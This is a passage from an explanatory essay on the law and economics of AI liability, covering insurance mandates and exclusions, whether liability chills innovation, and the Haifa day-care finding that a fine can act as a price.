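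The developers who most need this discipline are the least likely to buy insurance. If the developer has assets of 200,000, its expected loss without insurance is 20,000, but full cover costs at least 50,000. Most of that premium would protect victims from losses that the developer could never have paid. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell legal help from AI, many of which are young, have little money, and limit their liability by contract. If the law made insurance compulsory and insurers could check for the tests, even a poor developer would run them, or leave the business because it couldn't afford the premium. Shavell warns that requiring minimum assets can drive out firms that do more good than harm, and compulsory insurance could do the same.

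Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' checks and discounts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He thinks it can help most with catastrophic accidents that injure people other than a firm's customers, because the risk of losing business already gives firms a reason to protect their customers. He proposes a narrow mandate under which a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, would cover a few leading AI developers against catastrophe.

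However, insurers have been moving towards excluding AI losses from their policies. In 2026 the organisation that writes many standard American policies introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" (Jones Day, 2026). It is one of three such exclusions that insurers increasingly want permission to use, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, writes that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes early signs that some insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover, as the economic argument requires.

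An exclusion removes the insurer's checks but leaves the developer liable. A rich developer without cover has a strong reason to be careful, since it will bear the whole loss. A poor one goes back to skipping the tests, and its victims go unpaid. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers who stay in the market can turn good practice into common standards and make firms more willing to adopt AI, benefits that are lost when insurers withdraw.

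Liability can also discourage people from learning what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury an investigation's findings because they might prove negligence. Evidence from cyber insurance supports this. Rule 1 should weaken this motive, since the pedestrian's claim doesn't depend on proof of carelessness. If the city also sets up an office to look for fault, some of the motive will return.

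### Does liability discourage useful inventions?

The developer who cancelled a release worth 70,000 because it would have cost 90,000 was right to do so if no one else would have benefited from it. Shavell is unpersuaded by the general worry that strict liability discourages useful activities, and in this case the rule is meant to discourage the release. But developers seldom capture all the benefits of what they make. If the release would also have been worth 30,000 to people the developer couldn't charge, its total value was 100,000 and cancelling it was a mistake.

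The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022), studied American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants and suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the implant makers' own risk had not jumped. A developer of a general AI model might similarly stop selling to hospitals or taxi companies if it had to pay for their accidents. In an earlier paper, "Tort Reform and Innovation" (2017), Galasso and Luo found that when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. A hospital that pays for its mistakes will buy equipment that prevents them, which gives inventors a reason to make it.

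Recent work on AI consists mainly of predictions. Custers and colleagues accept that overlapping liabilities may discourage innovation, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns of excessive caution while a technology is new and uncertain. In Tsoy's model, strict minimum safety standards raise safety but reduce profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. None of these works measures how a rule like Rule 1 has affected AI companies. The example does suggest that a subsidy for useful research would be a better remedy than an exemption from liability, because an exemption would also remove the reason to run the tests.

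### When a fine becomes a price

Another objection is that a company that pays without being blamed may come to see injuries as something it can buy. The legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984). According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, a price is a payment for doing what is permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden. People respond to how high a price is, but they respond to a sanction mostly according to where the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is, because their costs typically jump when they cross it. Cooter classes strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction.

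He recommends prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't easily measure the harm. By this test, Rule 1 is right to set a price. A court can add up the pedestrian's bills and lost wages, but the council has little idea how many taxis the city should have. A sanction is better suited to false tips to the police, since clearly nobody should send them and the harm each one does is hard to measure.

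If people hear a penalty as a price, though, they may do more of what it was meant to discourage. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late, a teacher had to wait. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (less than three dollars) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped it. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

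| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because the teacher's extra time now looked like a service they could buy. Or they may have feared that the centre might expel their child, then learned that nothing worse than a small fine would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

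Later results are mixed. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues, in "Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?" (2010), found that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer where local authorities faced fines for failing to take them in. This is closer to the taxi case, because the fines fell on organisations. But Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late collections in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced a fine in 2013. The town had consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused the staff. It set higher fines for longer delays and richer parents, and it could exclude a child in extreme cases. It fined parents at all 32 of its centres, so there was no comparison group. Lateness was also rarer there before the fine, at about 0.6% of collections, compared with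 roughly 5% in Haifa.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, turned the Haifa study into an online survey with imaginary cases. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. People's predictions of their own behavior are weak evidence of what they do, but these answers are one more reason not to assume that the Haifa result holds generally.

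The Haifa fine also differed from Rule 1 because it was small and went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher who had to wait. Rule 1 charges the taxi company for the pedestrian's entire financial loss and pays the money to her. A company that treats this as a price will still run the tests whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent. But its engineers may hear that injuries are "covered" and stop worrying about those that no court would price correctly, such as a death. Asnières kept the power to exclude a child whatever the parents were willing to pay. Similarly, a city could withdraw the licence of a taxi company that hid a known fault, even if the company had paid every claim.
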